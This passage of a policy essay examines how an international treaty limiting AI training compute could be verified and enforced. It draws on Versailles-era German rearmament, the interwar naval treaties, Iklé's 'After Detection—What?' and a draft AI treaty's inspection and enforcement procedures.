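Before a sale, an ownership check requires the exporter to ask the buyer to name its parent companies, directors and main shareholders, and to state its intended use and data-centre address. Staff or software then compare the answers with company registers and government blacklists, and an outside auditor can check that the exporter did this properly.

Many exporters already do basic ownership checks. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough checks as only moderately effective, because the checks depend on good company data and do not track the chips after the sale. Comparing an order with the buyer's normal business is less reliable, since a smuggler can set up a company with a plausible business. In the Tampa case, that comparison would still have raised questions about the supposed property company.

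Cloud providers could check their customers' use of computing power in a similar way. For each customer, the provider would multiply the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and hours of use to get a total in FLOP. Auditors would compare the total with bills and system logs.

Baker and colleagues consider financial audits only a supplement because people can forge documents. That is reasonable for an AI treaty between rival governments, since either could order its banks and companies to help forge them. Financial records would have been more useful against the German navy in the 1920s because its front companies left records in countries that Germany did not control.

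### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A treaty could require AI companies to let their staff meet inspectors regularly and in private. If all staff attend, attendance does not reveal who reported a violation. The treaty could also offer rewards for reporting violations, and it could limit inspectors' questions to possible violations so that employees do not have to reveal trade secrets. These measures need little new technology and could start quickly, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were to the violator.

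Large AI projects involve many possible witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be 18 per cent. Whoever ran a secret project would probably choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the true chances could be much lower. AI systems are also taking over more of the research, which may reduce the number of people who need to know about a violation.

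Inspectors can also interview staff separately and compare their accounts. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages or break into computer systems without the suspected country's consent. Their findings are harder for other governments to check than those of inspectors, and nobody outside the agencies can say how often they would succeed.

### Tools set against the evasion routes

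The table compares what people could see at the time of the historical cases with what modern tools would add.

| Evasion route | What people saw at the time | What modern tools would add | What would stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stocks | Inspectors and informers found some depots but had no reliable starting total | Factory inventories, random returns and challenge inspections | Older chips missing from the inventory, especially in small clusters |
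| Front companies | Bank, payroll and share records existed, but foreign investigators rarely used them | Ownership checks before a sale and location checks afterwards | A buyer hidden behind several plausible companies, until someone traces the money |
| Foreign sites | Newspapers exposed the factories and shells; Polish spies learned about the tank school | Satellite images, customer reports and workload verification | Users of a data centre in a country that refuses to cooperate |
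| Preserved expertise | Attachés and inspectors noticed the hidden general staff and illegal training | Interviews, hiring records and reviews of training data | What people know, and small experiments that the rules allow |
| False figures | Photographs and a chance repair at Gibraltar revealed some oversized ships | Measurements during construction; for AI, reruns and power meters | Cheating smaller than the margin of error |
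| Design up to the limit | Navies could see each other's heavy cruisers | Independent tests of chips before export | Any product that really does meet the rule |

Modern tools would help most with hidden stocks and front companies, because all AI chips come from a few factories. Rifles came from many, and millions were already in circulation before anyone tried to count them. At foreign sites, the host country's cooperation would matter more than the technology. Satellites could probably have found the airfield at Lipetsk but could not have shown that the pilots were German.

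False figures would have been the easiest evasion to catch in the 1930s, since a few inspectors with measuring equipment and permission to board the Bismarck could have shown that it was heavier than declared. AI inspectors would also need access, along with verification technology that is still unfinished.

Preserved expertise is the hardest evasion route to deal with. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could review training data for signs of banned research. But it warns that checks on chip use would give high confidence only if they covered almost every relevant cluster, because running an existing model takes relatively few chips.

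### Finding a breach in time

A tool can detect a breach too late to be useful. An inspector who found the submarine parts in Kiel in January 1935 would have had about five months before the first boat entered service. Someone who traced the payment for CV 707, the Finnish-built prototype, when IvS ordered it in 1930 would have had more than four years.

Weighing the Bismarck when Germany launched it in February 1939 would have been too late for Britain to build a larger battleship before the war, since a new one took about four years to build. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear facilities during construction. Similar visits to the shipyard could have shown the thickness of the armour and the shape of the hull much earlier.

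In the Supermicro case, even a perfect inspection would have come too late. The company's audit came about three months after the alleged shipments of spring 2025, and the government's check came about seven months after. A random return request in late May could have exposed the problem within two days.

An AI training run leaves even less time. A cloud provider that reports its customers' use twice a year might reveal a forbidden run only months after it ended, when the developer already had the model. Rerunning recorded work has the same weakness unless inspectors do it almost continuously. Inventories, location checks and slow links between groups of chips are more useful for prevention because they make a large cluster harder to assemble.

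Governments could also require notice before a training run begins. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers a US-Chinese agreement that would ban large training runs unless the developer declared them in advance and allowed monitoring. The agreement would aim to reduce surprise, so discovering a violation late would still have some value if the other country had time to respond.

Late discovery can also deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. A slow scheme has to escape detection repeatedly. If inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret site each year, they have about a 66 per cent chance of finding it within three years. A training run that lasts a few days may face only one check, so deterring it would require a much higher chance of detection or a much heavier penalty.

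Governments need to start building these tools before they sign a treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly when governments decide to act. For AI chips, the inventory is the most urgent part, because inspectors can easily record a chip as it leaves the factory but may never find it once it has passed through several owners.

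## Violations that were known and went unanswered

By 1925 the Allies already had enough evidence against Germany to act on, though better tools would have given them more. The Control Commission had reported hidden weapons, illegal training and a revived general staff. Rearmament continued because Britain and France wanted different things from the treaty, and because enforcing it came to seem worse than tolerating the violations.

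### British and French aims

Most of the fighting in the west had taken place in France, and the French government wanted to keep Germany too weak to attack again. Britain and the United States promised in 1919 to defend France, but the promise lapsed after the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. France then relied more heavily on the disarmament clauses and on the Allied troops in the Rhineland.

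According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), Britain wanted Germany to carry out the main terms quickly and join the League, and it wanted the inspectors to leave within months. It worried more about the Soviet Union, German communists and an overly dominant France than about a German revival. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, also had an electoral motive, because he had campaigned to end conscription in Britain and a disarmed Germany would let him bring the troops home.

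The two governments also disagreed about penalties. France favoured occupying German territory, while Britain suspected France of planning to cripple Germany and preferred direct talks. At the peace conference, France had proposed requiring the League to take verification measures if Germany violated the treaty. Woodrow Wilson, the American president, objected, and the treaty left the decision to the League's Council, as Tanner describes.

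Threats worked when Britain and France made them together, as in the ultimatum of May 1921. Koch and colleagues conclude that the threat of occupation was the most effective sanction in the short term, although it may have deepened German resentment of the treaty.

### The rising cost of enforcement

The Ruhr occupation of 1923 showed that carrying out such a threat could harm the country that made it. German passive resistance stopped the inspections and much of the region's industry, and the French franc fell sharply in early 1924. That August, France agreed to leave the Ruhr within a year. It then had little reason to occupy German territory again over a violation such as hidden rifles.

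After the Locarno agreements of 1925, a dispute over disarmament would also have endangered the reconciliation that both governments valued. This helps explain why they did nothing when the press exposed Germany's military work in the Soviet Union in December 1926. Tanner argues that they had come to fear a German-Soviet alliance more than the treaty violations. Punishing Germany might have pushed it closer to Moscow. The fear was reasonable, but it gave them more reason to ignore Germany's illegal cooperation with the Soviet Union as that cooperation grew closer.

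The last Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years ahead of the treaty's schedule. Until then the Allies could penalise Germany simply by staying, but afterwards they would have had to send troops back in.

Many people in Britain had also come to think the treaty too harsh to enforce strictly. Its preamble had implied that the other powers would disarm too. They had not, and German officials pointed to this until Germany walked out of the League's disarmament conference in October 1933. General Wilhelm Groener, a former defence minister, argued that year that the treaty had driven young Germans into paramilitary groups such as the Nazis by abolishing conscription. Tanner blames the League's failure to achieve general disarmament more than the terms imposed on Germany.

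### Air force, conscription and the naval agreement of 1935

On 9 March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force. A week later he restored conscription and declared that the army would have 36 divisions, when the treaty allowed ten. After these announcements, governments did not need inspectors to establish that Germany was violating the treaty.

Britain protested, but in the same note it asked whether Hitler would still receive its foreign secretary, John Simon, who went to Berlin later that month. In April Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa and criticised Germany's action. The League's Council condemned it a few days later, but nobody imposed a penalty.

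On 18 June Britain signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, without French consent. Its main terms were:

- **Total:** The German fleet could reach 35 per cent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's fleets. This ratio was to be permanent, whatever other countries built.
- **Types of ship:** The ratio applied to each category separately, with some room for adjustment.
- **Submarines:** Germany could build up to 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, within the overall total. It could go up to 100 per cent if it decided that circumstances required this, after notifying Britain and discussing the matter.

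Forty-five per cent of Britain's submarine limit under the 1930 London treaty was about 23,700 tons, enough for more than ninety boats of the small type that Germany launched that summer.

The British government had serious reasons for making the agreement. Germany was going to build warships anyway, and nobody proposed to stop it by force. Britain had failed to negotiate an end to its naval race with Germany before 1914, and now Hitler was offering a permanent ratio between the two fleets. The Royal Navy also had to plan for Japan in the Pacific, so it wanted to know how large a fleet it might face in home waters. Limits on each type of ship would encourage Germany to build a balanced fleet, which the Admiralty preferred to one designed for raiding merchant ships.

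Germany's battleships were heavier than declared, but their total tonnage stayed within the limit for a time. Germany then claimed the right to equal submarine tonnage in December 1938 and renounced the agreement in April 1939. The agreement did political damage sooner, because Britain had rewarded Germany with a better limit two months after condemning it for breaking the treaty. Britain could drop its own objections to a larger German navy, but it could not change the treaty on behalf of France, and the two governments were now even less likely to act together. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, Britain and France again protested without using force.

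### Responses to false tonnage

The naval powers were just as cautious with one another. When Britain learned that an Italian cruiser was overweight, its foreign secretary said nothing to Rome. Britain also explained away the suspicious dimensions of the Bismarck. Only Japan's secrecy led to a firm response. In 1938, Britain, France and the United States raised their own limit on battleship size.

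A government may have reasons to keep quiet about a violation it has found. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that publicity can weaken an international agreement by revealing how common cheating is and by making each violation look more threatening to other states. Its evidence comes from nuclear weapons, but the argument fits the Italian cruiser. A public accusation might have led other navies to demand bigger ships too. Silence kept the treaty nominally intact, but it also let Italy cheat without penalty.

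### Fred Iklé's question

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in Foreign Affairs. Negotiators were then preoccupied with how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought they were neglecting what would happen after a violation was detected. He had already made the central point in a RAND Corporation paper, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), where he argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

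Deterrence depends on the chance of a response as well as the chance of detection. Suppose a violator gains G from cheating and loses L if it is caught and punished. If p is the chance of detection and r is the chance that detection leads to punishment, the threat deters cheating only if p × r × L is greater than G. With a 90 per cent chance of detection but only a 10 per cent chance of a response, the violator's loss would have to be more than 11 times its gain. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a 90 per cent chance of a response, a loss just over twice the gain would be enough.

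*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises the responses Iklé considered. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Economic and political sanctions might deter a cautious government but not an adventurous one, and the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. Britain and France did much the same after Locarno.

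Iklé divided military responses to violations into restorative and punitive measures. Restorative measures, such as the higher battleship limit of 1938, return the injured country to the position it would have had without the agreement. They are a weak deterrent, because a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off than if there had been no treaty. Punitive measures, such as a large military build-up, leave the violator worse off than before. To make that threat believable, a government must be ready to pay for more weapons and risk a faster arms race, and Britain and France were not ready to do either in 1935.

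Roberts adds that when a violation of an agreement among many countries threatens only the violator's neighbours, the other members have little reason to help enforce the rules. He points out that Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and that East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's.

### Versailles as an argument against AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) use the German case to reject any AI treaty with China. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They say the same happened under the Treaty of Versailles and in Soviet nuclear arms control. They also think China wants a treaty because it is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down.

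Their second argument is about verification. The same AI model can draft a legal document or a phishing campaign, and they believe that computing power, model parameters, engineers and electricity cannot be inspected or capped. (According to a footnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of this part of the article, and the two authors edited it.) They want the United States instead to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

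From at least 1926, governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to enforce it. But Versailles is a poor example of countries obeying a treaty and falling behind a dictatorship that cheats. Its disarmament clauses bound only Germany, so the Allies could not have fallen behind by obeying them. Britain and France were free to rearm and chose not to for years. Germany was also still a democracy when it committed the violations of the 1920s.

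The naval treaties are a better test because they bound both sides. Japan and Italy built heavier cruisers than they declared while the United States and Britain largely kept to the limits, as Dodge and Hochberg would predict. But the extra weight does not seem to have decided any battles, whereas an AI developer that secretly exceeded a training limit a hundredfold might gain far more.

The Soviet record is also less one-sided than they suggest. Koch and colleagues, whose study came from the same institute as Dodge and Hochberg's, examine a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in breach of a 1972 treaty on missile defence. The United States discovered the radar in 1983 and for six years would accept only its removal. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. It helped that the Soviet leadership had changed and that Washington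 did not need allies to agree. This was the only one of the study's four cases in which the violation was corrected peacefully.

Dodge and Hochberg's recommendation of export controls is also in tension with their own argument. Export controls depend on tracking the same chips that they say inspectors cannot control, and they describe how badly export controls leak. Export controls have the advantage of not needing China's consent, but the United States could keep them until a treaty had been shown to work, so it does not simply have to choose between the two.

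### Imposed and negotiated limits

Koch and colleagues find that governments are more likely to violate agreements forced on them. Germany's military leaders regarded evading the Treaty of Versailles as a patriotic duty from the beginning. To that extent, Versailles is an unfair comparison for an AI limit, which the United States and China would both have to accept willingly.

Under a negotiated mutual limit, either side can also penalize a violation by resuming what it gave up. The Allies could not do this when Germany violated Versailles by rearming. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that fear of such a response is the main reason governments keep these agreements. They cite a study of 48 wars, which found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always retaliated. That evidence comes from wartime, but American and Soviet nuclear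 treaties worked on a similar principle.

For AI, the threat to resume training would work best between governments that mainly feared falling behind. If they had agreed to the limit because they thought the technology might kill everyone, resuming training would add to the danger, so a violator might doubt that they would do it.

In other respects enforcement would be harder than it was after 1919. France could occupy the Ruhr, but nobody can occupy part of China or the United States to enforce a limit on AI. Britain and France also held back for reasons that had little to do with how Germany came to sign the treaty. Trade, other negotiations and fear of escalation could lead governments to overlook violations of a freely signed treaty too.

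### Monitoring as a source of warning

Daley defends only an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, not the stronger step of capping them. He thinks such an agreement is plausible only if neither the United States nor China expects a small lead to become permanent, since a country that expected to win outright would gain nothing by warning its rival.

Warnings were useful in the 1930s when a country could respond alone. Japan's notice that it would leave the naval treaties gave Britain and the United States two years to prepare new battleships. Warnings were less useful when several governments had to agree on a response, as in 1935. This supports Daley's view that a warning system can be worthwhile without a promise of joint punishment. But governments can also fail to use a warning, as Britain did when it misread the Bismarck's dimensions.

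Drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, Daley notes that closer monitoring can endanger the country being monitored. A country needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but it may also see weaknesses that it could exploit in a war or an arms race. If no level of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, they will not reach an agreement.

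The severity of the trade-off between verification and secrecy depends on what inspectors need to measure. An inspector who measured the Bismarck's armour would have learned which shells could penetrate it, but measuring its draught would have exposed the false tonnage while revealing much less. For AI, methods that check records without showing inspectors the underlying data could reduce the problem, if they work. The trade-off hardly arose in the Versailles negotiations because Germany had no power to refuse inspection, which is another reason not to assume that China or the United States would accept similar access.

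Daley also argues that no technical test can settle how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The Allies made the same kind of judgement in 1926, when they accepted German promises and withdrew the inspectors with several violations unresolved.

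Governments have often accepted little verification. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. The paper concludes that the most durable verification systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it.

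### After a breach of an AI limit

The MIRI draft treaty tries to answer Iklé's question in advance. A government that suspects a violation notifies the other party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the treaty's Executive Council can order an inspection, and the inspected country must grant access within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

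The inspection procedure is weak because the Council must agree by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. The article on inspections makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The League, by contrast, could order an inspection in Germany by majority vote.

Using force would need less agreement, because any member with "credible evidence" of a serious violation could take Protective Actions, which the Council would review afterwards. A government that could not get an inspection approved might therefore go straight to sabotage or a strike. Members would promise not to retaliate, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States keeping that promise after an attack on its own data centres.

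Force can also fail or rest on a mistake. Scher and colleagues cite the December 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent, but Koch and colleagues found that it was counterproductive. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, partly because Iraq had not accounted for its banned weapons, and then discovered that Iraq had already destroyed virtually all of them.

Even without a veto, the complaint procedure could take six days, plus the time the Council needed to decide, before inspectors entered a building. In those six days, a cluster of about 1,900 H100s running at half speed could reach the draft's limit for new training, 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how long clusters of other sizes would take.

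| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

A response could therefore come in time if a dangerous model needed much more computation than the limit allowed and someone noticed the training early. Each year, better training methods would bring the computation needed closer to the limit. A response would probably come too late to stop a training run on a large cluster that nobody had suspected before the run began.

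After training a model, the violator could copy it to other sites within hours. Destroying the original data centre would not remove those copies, although taking away chips would limit how many copies could run at once. Scher and colleagues accept that governments need to act before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as further training.

The draft's more promising measures would take effect earlier. If inspectors could not establish what a declared group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off until they could. Nobody would first have to prove a violation or persuade other governments to impose a penalty. The Council might also be able to disable chips remotely, if engineers could make that secure, and it could cap chip production to prevent stockpiling. None of these measures would stop a hidden cluster or a government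 that openly refused to comply.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the existing chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI models, and accepted a much shorter warning in return.
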